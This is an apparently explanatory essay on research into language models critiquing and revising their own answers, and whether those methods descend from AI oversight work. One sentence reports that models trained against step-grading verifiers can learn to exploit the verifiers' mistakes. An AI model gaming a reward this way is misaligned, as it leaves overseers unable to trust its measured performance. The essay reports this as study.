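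On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and when it did change, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answers far more often on CommonsenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there are all somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. The accuracy of Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62 to 36.5 per cent on GSM8K.

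The evidence of harm is weaker for the stronger models, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, which answered samples of only 200 questions. With the best of three wordings of the critique request, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on GSM8K, which is one question, so it is safer to conclude that the loop had no effect for that model.

Huang and colleagues also made a comparison at equal compute, but for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. The 2018 oversight proposal had a human judge, but here the copies address only each other. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 scored 76.7 per cent, debate with nine responses in total scored 83.0, and a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate mostly works as a less efficient kind of voting. They did not need this test for self-correction,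 because it had already scored lower than a single answer.

Their third objection concerns Self-Refine's sentence-writing task. The drafting prompt did not clearly ask the model to use all of the 20 to 30 given words, whereas the critique prompt asked which were missing. Huang and colleagues added an instruction to the drafting prompt to include all of them. GPT-3.5's first drafts then covered 81.8 per cent of the words, more than the 67.0 per cent that Madaan and colleagues had reported after the full loop. Running the loop on the better drafts lowered the figure to 75.1 per cent.

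They limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that models can revise for style or safety, as in constitutional revision, because a model can usually tell whether a reply is inappropriate.

### GPT-4 as a checker of plans

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), of Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, studied the checking step directly in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* They used Blocksworld, an old planning exercise in which a hand restacks blocks one at a time and can't lift a block that has another on top. A program can judge every answer. GPT-4 wrote a plan, checked it in response to a second prompt, and used any criticism to try again, for up to 15 rounds.

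As a checker, GPT-4 approved 54 of the 55 valid final plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Self-critique raised the success rate from 40 per cent with a single plan to 55 per cent, though Valmeekam and colleagues point out that extra attempts could account for the rise. Their abstract describes self-critique as diminishing performance in comparison with an external checker, which brought the success rate to 88 per cent.

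The 2024 study by Stechly and colleagues added three tasks and a way to test that explanation. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring, which the group had already tried in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), used small graphs. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with the names of the actions replaced by misleading ones, so that familiar stories about stacking blocks are no help. Each task had 100 problems, and the table gives the percentage solved:

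| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | A program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, a program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

When tested separately on checking answers, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 357 of 382 incorrect ones. In the earlier Blocksworld study, it had approved almost everything. In both cases, its verdict had little to do with whether the answer was correct. Its written critiques of colourings cited many lines that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out correctly that an expression came to 24 and then marked it wrong.

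In the last column, GPT-4 gets no critique. It gets the same question repeatedly, with no record of its earlier attempts, until a program accepts an answer. This did about as well as detailed criticism on two tasks, and with 25 attempts it did better on three. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. Blocksworld is an exception, since GPT-4 solved 87 per cent of the problems there when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60 per cent when told only that the plan was wrong and 72 per cent with 25 fresh attempts. GPT-4 could evidently use good criticism of a plan, although it could not write such criticism itself.

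### Sorting the methods of 2022 and 2023

By 2024 the literature contained confident claims that models could correct themselves and equally confident claims that they couldn't. Kamoi and colleagues argue that the papers were answering three different questions:

- Can a model improve its best first answer with nothing but its own judgement?
- Can it do so with outside information?
- Is the final result better than what other methods produce?

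They then ask whether an experiment could answer its question. A setting is unrealistic if the loop uses correct answers, which nobody has in practice. It is unfair if the drafting step had a worse prompt or less information than the revising step, since the loop then gets credit for repairing a handicap. Applied to the methods covered so far, the sorting comes out like this:

| Method | Source of the criticism | How Kamoi and colleagues class it |
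|---|---|---|
| Constitutional revision | The model | Unfair: the first prompt did not ask for a harmless answer |
| Self-Refine | The model | Unfair: weak or mistaken drafting prompts |
| RCI, main reasoning tests | The model, with correct answers as the stopping rule | Unrealistic |
| RCI without that rule | The model | Negative result |
| Reflexion, Wikipedia questions | Correct answers | Unrealistic |
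| Reflexion, household tasks and code | Simulator or tests | Fair |
| Self-Debugging | Code interpreter | Fair |
| CRITIC | Interpreter or search engine | Fair |
| CRITIC without tools | The model | Negative result |
| RARR | Search engine | Unfair: the draft had no search |
| Saunders and colleagues | A model trained on human critiques | Fair |

Every method rated "fair" relies on a tool, a simulator or training rather than on the model's own prompted judgement. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is writing the critique, since models revise well enough when the feedback is reliable. Olausson and colleagues had earlier found much the same for code.

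"Fair" means only that the loop started from the best available draft. Whether the same computation would have done more good elsewhere is the third question, which Kamoi and colleagues consider unsettled because few papers compared their loops with strong alternatives such as voting. The label "unfair" is also a little harsh on constitutional revision, since Anthropic's researchers wanted training data and did not set out to measure self-correction. Still, Ganguli and colleagues showed soon afterwards that a large model gives less biased answers if the first prompt asks for them, which is the comparison Kamoi and colleagues found missing.

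Some researchers who doubt that finding an error is easier than avoiding it make an exception for tasks that are unusually easy to check. If a model is asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. They also include the Game of 24, because anyone can see whether an expression makes 24. But GPT-4's score on that game fell from 5 to 3 when it checked its own answers, so a model can fail to check properly even when checking is easy in principle.

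### Spelling out the check

That suggests telling the model how to check. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a Google DeepMind paper, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) returned to Blocksworld with models from 2024. Their critique prompt gives the rules of the domain and has the model go through the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model looks up the conditions, decides whether they hold, and writes down the state of the blocks afterwards. If the model judges the plan wrong, the plan and critique go into the prompt for the next attempt, for up to ten rounds.

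Self-critique raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on the Arizona group's Blocksworld problems from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent, and to 89.3 per cent with a vote across five critiques of each plan. With a perfect checker in the loop instead, accuracy reached 91.5 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68.0 to 89.5 per cent.

The gain shrank as parts of the prompt were removed. On a harder set, where about 56 per cent of the initial plans were correct, the full instructions raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. Accuracy was 74.4 per cent without the rules of the domain, 64.0 without the numbered checking steps as well, and 57.5 when the prompt merely asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning it through. Vague requests therefore explain much of the earlier failure. A model can check a plan reliably if it has been told to simulate the plan. A person can write those instructions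 for Blocksworld because its rules are short and complete, but nobody can do the same for a proof or a legal argument.

Bohnet and colleagues do not compare their loop, which used about six model calls per problem, with the same number of fresh attempts. But extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain. Stechly and colleagues had also tried a majority vote among 15 plans, with no checker, and it raised GPT-4's score only from 40 to 42 per cent.

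### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead changed the model's weights. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a problem, receives a fixed message that there might be an error in its solution, and answers again without writing a critique.

Ordinary training did not teach this. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections produced models that hardly changed their answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer had the same effect, because a model can earn full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. SCoRe avoids this in two stages:

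1. The model earns reward for its second answer only, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to correct.
2. The model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress.

The bonus is α·(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where α is a positive constant and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Turning a wrong answer into a right one adds α to the reward, and turning a right answer into a wrong one subtracts α.

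The results on MATH, a set of competition problems, give the share of all problems that the second attempt fixed and broke:

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| The same with Self-Refine prompts | 52.8 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The same after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The 15.6-point improvement in the abstract is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points on the second attempt before training and a gain of 4.4 after it. About 14 of those points come from the model turning fewer right answers into wrong ones, and only about one from fixing more wrong answers. On programming problems, however, the second attempt beat the first by 12.2 points, mostly because the trained model fixed about twice as many programs.

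SCoRe also beat independent sampling at equal compute, which the prompted loops had failed to do. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent answers gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting gained 10.5.

Kumar and colleagues' model corrects itself without outside help when in use, but it learned to do so from a program that judged its answers against the correct ones thousands of times during training.

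### Models that check as they think

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, started a line of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In a later addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues write that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning to try different strategies, recognise its mistakes and refine its thinking. The model drafts, criticises and revises within one piece of text, and it controls when it does each.

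The training signal usually comes from a checker. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds. One is a fixed rule, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. The other is a trained model, or verifier, that scores a solution, which is useful when there is no known answer. Some verifiers give only a number, and others write a critique first. In the comparisons the paper reviews, those that write critiques are often better at picking the best of several solutions. When the reward in reinforcement learning comes from verifiers that grade every step, the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes, and grading only the final outcome sometimes works better.

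They also find that a model's skill at verifying solutions correlates closely with its skill at solving the problems, at least in maths and code. This counts against a strong form of the original assumption, because if recognising errors were a separate and easier ability, weak solvers could be good critics.

Reasoning training has made a large difference on graph colouring, the task where GPT-4 had been worst at critiquing its own answers. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) found that reasoning models decisively outperform ordinary ones, although they still have some trouble exploring all the possibilities.

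A separate round of prompted criticism adds little to such models. In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a self-check prompt on two small models derived from the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent for the smaller model and stayed at 74.6 for the larger. They then trained the models to analyse their own wrong solutions, rewarding only the words of the analysis and only if the new answer was right. This raised the averages to 64.8 and 77.8. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers had already reached 62.5 and 76.4, so learning to write useful self-criticism accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

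### Do the negative results still hold?

In the broadest benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found mixed results. They tested RCI, Self-Refine, Reflexion, CRITIC and other methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each, and averaged the scores over several models. Self-Refine beat a plain prompt on all six sets where they tried it. RCI lowered the score on four of seven. Reflexion without tools lost between 10 and 19 points on five of six sets, but with tools it gained on all six. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting score whichever method they added.

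Some of these gains are doubtful. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than Self-Refine with a fraction of the compute. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised the score from 18.6 to 40.7. GPQA normally has four options, so 18.6 is worse than guessing, which suggests that many first answers failed because of their format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes this problem in general. A first answer may run out of space or leave a placeholder unfilled, so the scoring program can't score it. A revision that only repairs the format then counts as a better answer.

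Measurements from June 2026 cover newer models. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models with no outside feedback. These are some of their results, in per cent. SAT is the classic problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a long logical formula comes out true. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, here the ones without answer options:

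| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | BBEH, first answer | BBEH, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 28.8 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 80.9 | 82.3 |

All of these gains are statistically significant. SAT is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and here the old argument finally holds for language models. Revision turned at most 2.1 per cent of the SAT answers from right to wrong, against as many as 13 per cent on the other reasoning sets. Within BBEH, the gain was larger on the parts where answers were easier to verify.

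Stronger models have less to gain, and the rates from the formula above show why. On BBEH, Flash Lite fixed about 24 per cent of its wrong answers and broke 25 per cent of its right ones. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 9 per cent of its wrong answers and broke less than 1 per cent of its right ones, and it mostly couldn't find the errors it still made. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models also corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

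There are exceptions in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, a word game in which a player gives one-word clues, because it replaced its first clue about 99 per cent of the time. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning, a model with reasoning training, rose from 74.0 to 78.3 per cent on a set of questions about cause and effect. Stav and colleagues did not compare methods at equal compute, so some of their gains might shrink against a vote among fresh answers.

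The 2023 title claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date. Models now routinely do so within a single answer because developers trained them to. The narrower finding, about prompting a model to critique its finished answer, holds up better. With strong models, the added critique rarely does harm any more, but it helps little unless the answer is easy to check. Models stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest in these tests, have since come out, and an extra round will help them even less if the pattern continues.

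### What lasted from 2023

The parts of the 2023 methods that brought in outside information have lasted best. The main example is the test-and-repair cycle from program repair, which coding agents now run routinely. Even the sceptics recommended outside feedback. Huang and colleagues cite Self-Debugging and CRITIC as examples of useful feedback, and Kambhampati's group proposes letting a model guess until an external checker accepts. GenProg did something similar in 2012, using random edits instead of a model's guesses.

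Self-checking without outside help also lasted, but it came from reinforcement learning against known answers and tests rather than from the prompts of 2023. Its nearest forerunner among the works discussed here is CodeRL, which rewarded programs by their test results in 2022. SCoRe and the procedure that Stav and colleagues used for SAT, where revision helped most, both revise answers directly, without a critique step. Direct revision was the baseline to beat in the critique papers.

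Written critiques have remained in use mainly where researchers trained the critic or where someone else reads the critique. Examples include verifiers that explain their scores and the code-reviewing models that OpenAI developed for people. Saunders and colleagues relied on training and on choosing among several critiques, and the prompted methods did neither. Self-Refine and RCI most resemble the oversight work in the step where a model writes a single critique of its own draft, and that step has lasted least as a way to improve reasoning.

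## How strong is the case for descent from oversight research?

Anyone who thinks the prompted methods of 2023 descend from oversight research has to defend four claims, which match the four degrees of debt:

1. Oversight researchers published the critique-and-revise loop first.
2. The people who built the prompted methods knew that work.
3. They took the loop, or parts of it, from there.
4. Without it, the prompted methods would have come later or looked different.

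The claims get harder to prove as the list goes on, and any of the first three could be true while the next is false.

### Which loop came first

Which work came first depends on how the loop is defined. If one model has to write an answer, criticise it in ordinary language and then revise it, Saunders and colleagues published the earliest clear case in June 2022. Bai and colleagues did the same by prompting alone in December, three months before Reflexion.

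The answer changes under a looser definition that doesn't require the model to supply the criticism. Yasunaga and Liang had a working loop in 2020 with a compiler as critic, and Tandon and colleagues had one in 2021 with a person as critic. The definition matters because the 2023 methods used different kinds of critic. Much of the gain in Self-Debugging and CRITIC came from test results and search results, so program repair and automated fact-checking are at least as close to them as the company papers are. Oversight research clearly came first only for the step in which a model criticises its own draft in words, which is central to RCI and Self-Refine. In the other three methods, the criticism usually comes partly from a test, a simulator or a tool.

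### What the later authors had read

RCI, Self-Refine, Self-Debugging and CRITIC all cite both company papers. Neither version of Reflexion cites either, so its citations give no sign that its authors knew the critique research.

But in the slides for a June 2023 talk, *Verbal RL via Self-Reflection*, Shinn (2023) explains critique methods with a diagram of a model's output leading to a critique, and names the OpenAI paper as the source. The next slide replaces the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a reward in words, and the one after that introduces verbal reinforcement learning (RL), the conference version's name for Reflexion. So Shinn, Reflexion's first author, knew the OpenAI paper within three months of posting the method. This shows that a missing citation proves little, though it doesn't show that Shinn knew the paper in March, since people often teach ideas in a different order from the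 one in which they had them.

The first version of Reflexion also has a weaker link to the critique paper. Its reference list includes WebGPT, which William Saunders co-wrote, and InstructGPT, whose second author is Jeff Wu. Saunders and Wu were two of the critique paper's three lead authors. Shinn and colleagues had therefore come across other work by the critique researchers, if only as names in a bibliography.

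The main objection to the evidence of exposure is that almost none of it predates the methods. The exception is Self-Refine, whose co-author Sean Welleck had cited the OpenAI paper in autumn 2022.

Researchers could also easily come across this work without reading it closely. On 26 March 2023, a machine-learning researcher who had heard of Reflexion only the day before published a blog post that connected it to both Constitutional AI and the OpenAI paper. The post describes OpenAI's critiques as a way to reduce the work of human raters, and says that self-reflection goes a step further by asking whether critiques can improve an answer without a person. But Saunders and colleagues had already tested this in the OpenAI paper. The blogger remembered that the paper was about helping people but had missed or forgotten its work on revision. If the 2023 teams read the paper in the same way, they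 could have cited it accurately without having learned the loop from it.

### What they took

The 2023 papers borrow plenty from other sources. Reflexion uses ReAct, Self-Refine repeats an experiment by Welleck, and people such as Denny Zhou and Luyu Gao carried ideas from one project to the next. Nothing so concrete connects these methods to the OpenAI and Anthropic papers. The five 2023 papers share no authors with either, and none reports using OpenAI's published critiques or Anthropic's published prompts. RCI took only the finding that models can detect errors in their own output, and CRITIC took a way of testing.

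A defender of descent can reply that the finding was the valuable part, so a borrowed prompt is the wrong thing to look for. It was common knowledge that people improve their work by criticising and rewriting it, but in 2021 nobody knew whether a language model could do so. The oversight researchers were among the first to test this carefully.

This is a good reply, but it carries less weight in 2023 than it would have in 2022, because by March 2023 the finding was very easy to rediscover. The blogger did it in about a day, by asking GPT-4 whether a poem that was not supposed to rhyme had met the assignment. GPT-4 apologised that it had not and wrote a better one. A researcher who had never heard of oversight could have learned the same thing by talking to a chatbot.

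The table gives the highest degree of debt the evidence supports for each method. The last column names the clearest debt to other research. "Conversational repair" is the method Xia and Zhang published in January 2023.

| Method | To the OpenAI critique paper | To Constitutional AI | Clearest debt elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional revision | Exposure | (the same work) | Adoption: chain-of-thought prompting |
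| Conversational repair | Priority | Priority | Adoption: the 2021 Google study of code generation |
| Reflexion | Priority in March 2023, exposure by June | Priority | Adoption: ReAct |
| Self-Refine | Exposure | Exposure | Adoption, probably dependence: the team's own work on corrections |
| RCI | Adoption of a finding | Adoption of a finding | Exposure: research on planning and agents |
| Self-Debugging | Exposure, perhaps adoption | Exposure, perhaps adoption | Adoption, probably dependence: program repair |
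| CRITIC | Adoption of a way of testing | Exposure | Adoption: chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. A stricter reader would downgrade RCI to exposure, because acknowledging a motive is not the same as borrowing part of a method. A more generous reader would say Constitutional AI adopted the loop from the OpenAI and New York groups, because Ethan Perez belonged to the New York group and then worked on Anthropic's paper. But Constitutional AI is partly oversight research, so that change would strengthen the connection between the two company papers without connecting either more closely to the prompted methods.

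### Would the prompted methods have come anyway?

The case for dependence rests on RCI's own account and on the timing. Anthropic published Constitutional AI in mid-December 2022 and released the prompts. By January, the RCI and CRITIC teams were collecting results from OpenAI's models, and by the end of March, Reflexion, Self-Refine and RCI were all public.

Even if RCI would not have existed without the company papers, Reflexion and Self-Refine would still have appeared within the same ten days, giving people two versions of the idea to build on. A single paper depends on earlier work if its own authors needed it, but a whole wave of papers does so only if nearly every team needed it, since one independent team is enough to start the wave. The fourth claim is therefore much more demanding than the example of RCI suggests.

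The weaker half of the claim, that the wave would have looked different, is easier to defend. Without the company papers, researchers might have worked more on tests and tools and less on having models critique their own work. CRITIC might not have measured how well ChatGPT could judge its own answers. These would be real influences, but on emphasis and analysis, and saying that self-refinement "came from" oversight research would lead readers to imagine a larger one.

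There are two rival explanations of where the methods came from.

### Separate roots

One possibility is that each method grew out of research unrelated to overseeing AI, often the team's own. On this view, Chen and colleagues' Self-Debugging came from program repair, Self-Refine from work on corrections in ordinary language, Reflexion from research on agents, and Gou and colleagues' CRITIC from the way people use search engines and other tools to check what they write.

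The roots of self-refinement predate language models. The March 2023 blog post calls self-critique an old idea that people had re-implemented many times, and lists some earlier forms. In robotics, planning programs start from a rough guess and use search to improve it. In actor-critic methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, one network chooses actions and another learns to estimate how good they are. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, started from the move its network proposed and refined it by searching ahead. Reflexion's first version, with its states, actions and rewards, fits this tradition without reference to oversight research.

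The weakness of this explanation is that in nearly all of these traditions the criticism comes from something other than the system that wrote the answer. It comes from a compiler, a test, a user, a search engine or a second network, and is often just a number. The older research mostly lacked a model that criticized its own answers in words. The nearest exceptions are Re3, which looked for only one kind of fault, and the hints in Welleck's paper, which GPT-3 wrote with access to the correct answers.

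The roots are also less separate than the explanation requires, because Saunders and colleagues cited Ahmed Elgohary's work on database queries, the 2021 Google study and the chain-of-thought paper, and the teams behind Self-Refine, conversational repair and Self-Debugging each built on one of these three sources. Some of the resemblance between oversight research and the later methods therefore comes from shared sources.

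### Why the methods arrived together

The other explanation is convergent invention. Many people had wanted a loop like this, and several groups built one as soon as models could follow instructions well enough to criticise a text. The most striking evidence is the clustering of papers in March 2023. Reflexion appeared on 20 March, and Self-Refine and RCI on 30 March. The obvious trigger is GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March.

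GPT-4 came too late to explain the idea. Shinn and colleagues ran the first version of Reflexion on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and Kim and colleagues had been running RCI's experiments since January. GPT-4 probably did more for the papers' reception than for their invention. In the blogger's tests, GPT-4 correctly identified that its poem rhymed, while GPT-3.5 denied that its own rhyming poem did, and Anthropic's Claude also failed to identify the problem. But GPT-4 did not always correct the errors it identified. After acknowledging a mistake in multiplying two five-digit numbers, it gave another wrong answer. On a river-crossing puzzle with a changed rule, it acknowledged misreading the rule and then proposed the same bad first move. The blogger still concluded that models can criticise better than they can generate, and readers trying GPT-4 that month could see why a paper about self-reflection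 might matter.

The more likely trigger is the group of models that OpenAI released in late November 2022, including ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, which CRITIC used. Both the RCI and CRITIC teams were at work within about two months. The wave of papers the following spring suggests a common cause, but Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper came out about two weeks after ChatGPT, so the timing fits the models and the paper equally well as triggers.

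Xia and Zhang's team, which posted its conversational repair loop in January 2023, and the Reflexion team are more informative because neither shows any sign of having used the oversight papers. If they developed self-refinement at about the same time as groups with a visible connection to oversight research, that connection was probably not decisive. Either team may have read more than it cited, as Shinn had by June.

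Informal inventions point the same way. Noah Goodman, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, described an agent called Meta-Prompt in a blog post, and LangChain's *Meta-Prompt* gives a version for the company's toolkit for building programs on language models. The agent works as follows:

1. It starts with no instructions and talks to a user, who makes requests and complains about the results.
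2. At the end of the conversation, a fixed prompt tells the model to criticise the assistant's performance and then to rewrite the assistant's instructions.
3. The next conversation begins with the new instructions and no other memory of what happened.

In LangChain's demonstration, the user asks for an argument that people should always eat pasta with olives. The user then complains that the answer is not a poem, and later that it does not sound enough like a pirate. After three failures, the model adds to the instructions that this user wants poems or pirate-speak. The second conversation opens with a pirate poem. The user says it is too long, then complains that the shorter version is not a poem, and accepts the third attempt, a poem with very little pirate-speak.

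Goodman's loop carries a written lesson from one attempt to the next, much as Reflexion does, and Shinn credits Goodman on the slide that introduces verbal reinforcement learning. The only fixed part of the loop is a prompt of about 150 words. Several people could easily come up with an idea independently when it takes so little effort to try. Shinn's talk opens with an even simpler example, in which a user asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for a sentence of 11 words and gets one of 10. Told to check the sentence in detail, the model numbers the words, finds the mistake and writes a new sentence with 12. After another check, it writes one with 11. An ordinary user could come up with this exchange without knowing any research.

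The availability of capable models can't be the whole explanation either. Saunders and colleagues reported in June 2022 that the public InstructGPT models could already write surprisingly helpful critiques. If a capable public model were enough, general-purpose loops should have appeared that summer. Some prompted systems, such as Re3 and RARR, came out in the autumn, but each checked for only one kind of fault. General-purpose loops took nine months to appear. Better models and the attention that ChatGPT drew to prompting may explain the delay. Constitutional AI may also help explain the timing, because it gave a worked example of a self-critique loop in the middle of the gap.

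### A debt through the models

Even if self-refinement was invented independently of the critique paper, alignment researchers may have helped make it possible. The models that made the loop easy to invent followed instructions well partly because OpenAI had trained them with human feedback, a method that alignment researchers had done much to develop. Jeff Wu worked on both InstructGPT and the critique paper, and Jan Leike was a senior figure in both projects.

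This seems to be the most plausible way in which the prompted methods might have depended on alignment research, but it is a weak argument for descent from oversight research in particular. The training supplied a general ability to follow instructions, and criticising a draft is only one of its many uses. Models could also gain that ability without preference judgements from people, since Google researchers had shown in 2022 that fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks written as instructions improves models too. Models also had to become large, which had little to do with alignment. A person worried about safety research speeding up AI might care about this route more than any other, but that concern would apply equally to human feedback as a whole and has little bearing on research on critiques.

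### How surveys tell the story

Later surveys make the descent from oversight research look more certain than the original papers do. In its opening, the survey by Kamoi and colleagues cites Constitutional AI and Self-Refine together for the approach of improving answers through self-correction. The appendix that Gou and colleagues added to CRITIC starts with OpenAI's paper and continues to the 2023 methods. Both are lists of similar methods in which the earlier ones happen to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, though a reader could easily take either list to mean that the later methods descended from the earlier ones.

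In their survey, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024) classify methods of automated correction by whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from an external system. They value automated correction because it makes language models easier to deploy with minimal human intervention, whereas Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques to help humans intervene more effectively. The classification leaves out this difference in purpose, so it groups a model trained to advise human judges with one that edits its own code.

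Introductions to papers are also poor evidence of where a method came from. *Critic-CoT*, a 2025 paper on training models to criticise their own reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought), presents constant reflection and revision as a feature of human reasoning, citing Hegel, Kierkegaard and Popper. It says this has inspired work on self-criticism in language models, such as RCI, Reflexion and Self-Refine. At least one of these, the RCI paper, describes its inspiration quite differently. Researchers often use the first paragraph of a paper to make a topic sound important, so citations there deserve less weight than those attached to a method or an experiment.

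### The two lines merge

The same paper, *Critic-CoT*, shows how far oversight and self-refinement had merged by 2025. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) call self-criticism a "promising potential solution to scalable oversight" because it reduces the cost of human annotation, and they cite the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling in support. They distinguish their method from OpenAI's 2022 and 2024 critic models, which they say depend on outside feedback.

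Their training procedure has four steps:

1. A model solves a maths problem step by step. The researchers know the right answer.
2. A critic labels each step right or wrong. If it finds a wrong step, it rewrites the solution from that point. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, plays the critic at first, and the model in training takes over later.
3. A program checks the result. It keeps a critique of a wrong solution only if the rewrite reaches the right answer, and a critique of a right solution only if the critic found no fault.
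4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the critiques and rewrites that remain.

The researchers started from Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, which solved 50.4 per cent of 500 competition problems before training. After training, its first answers were right 57.6 per cent of the time, and repeated criticism and revision raised that to 57.8, which is one more problem. Critiques helped more when they were used to discard answers. A majority vote among 96 solutions scored 64.6 per cent, and 66.6 per cent after removing the solutions the critic had marked as wrong. With 512 solutions, this filtering added 3 points. On easier school maths problems, revision raised the score from 91.7 to 93.3 per cent. The results on the harder problems resemble what OpenAI's team had found with summaries three years before, when choosing among several attempts did as well as revising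 one.

Saunders and colleagues used "scalable oversight" to mean helping a person judge answers that are hard to judge, whereas Zheng and colleagues mean that researchers don't have to pay people to write critiques. Zheng and colleagues' method works because a program can check each answer against a known solution. Step 3 would have nothing to check against on tasks without known answers, which are the ones that worried the oversight researchers. Zheng and colleagues did find gains on other tests, such as law school admission questions and common-sense reasoning, so some of the skill carried over. But those questions also have known answers, and no person used the critiques to judge anything.

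The lines of research merged partly because their methods had always been similar, and partly because researchers on reasoning began to use the oversight researchers' vocabulary for their own aims. Descent is easier to see in retrospect, because a reader who starts with the literature of 2025 finds Leike, Saunders and Self-Refine cited within a few lines of one another and may assume they were always part of one discussion.

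### What would settle dependence

Dated drafts, early prompts and code repository histories from the winter of 2022–23 would be the most useful new evidence, and would help more than further reading of the finished papers. Shinn and colleagues, for example, made Reflexion's code and logs public. If any team's early prompt repeated the wording of Anthropic's critique requests, it would be hard to deny that the team had borrowed from them. A team that had a working loop before December 2022 could not have taken it from Constitutional AI.

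Comparing the first versions of papers with later ones would also help, because researchers can add citations late and for social reasons. Gou and colleagues posted CRITIC on 19 May 2023 and last revised it on 21 February 2024, after ICLR had accepted it. ICLR publishes its reviews, so readers can check whether a reviewer asked how CRITIC related to earlier work on critique. If one did, the appendix that begins with OpenAI may be a reply to that reviewer rather than evidence of where the method came from. The same applies to any comparison that a team added between posting a paper and publishing it.

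Interviews could fill some of the remaining gaps if the questions were specific. Researchers asked whether the OpenAI paper influenced them may say yes out of politeness or no out of pride. It would be better to ask when they first had a model criticise its own answer, what they had been reading, and what they expected to happen. Even frank answers may be inaccurate, because after years of surveys that put OpenAI first, some authors may now remember the story that way.

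No record could show directly what would have happened without the oversight papers. The nearest substitute is a comparison of teams that had the same models but had not read those papers. Reflexion and conversational repair are the best candidates at present, and both suggest that researchers would have found the loop in early 2023 anyway. The case for independent discovery would be much stronger if both teams confirmed that they had not known the oversight papers at the time. If they and every other team had known them, dependence would become a serious possibility again.
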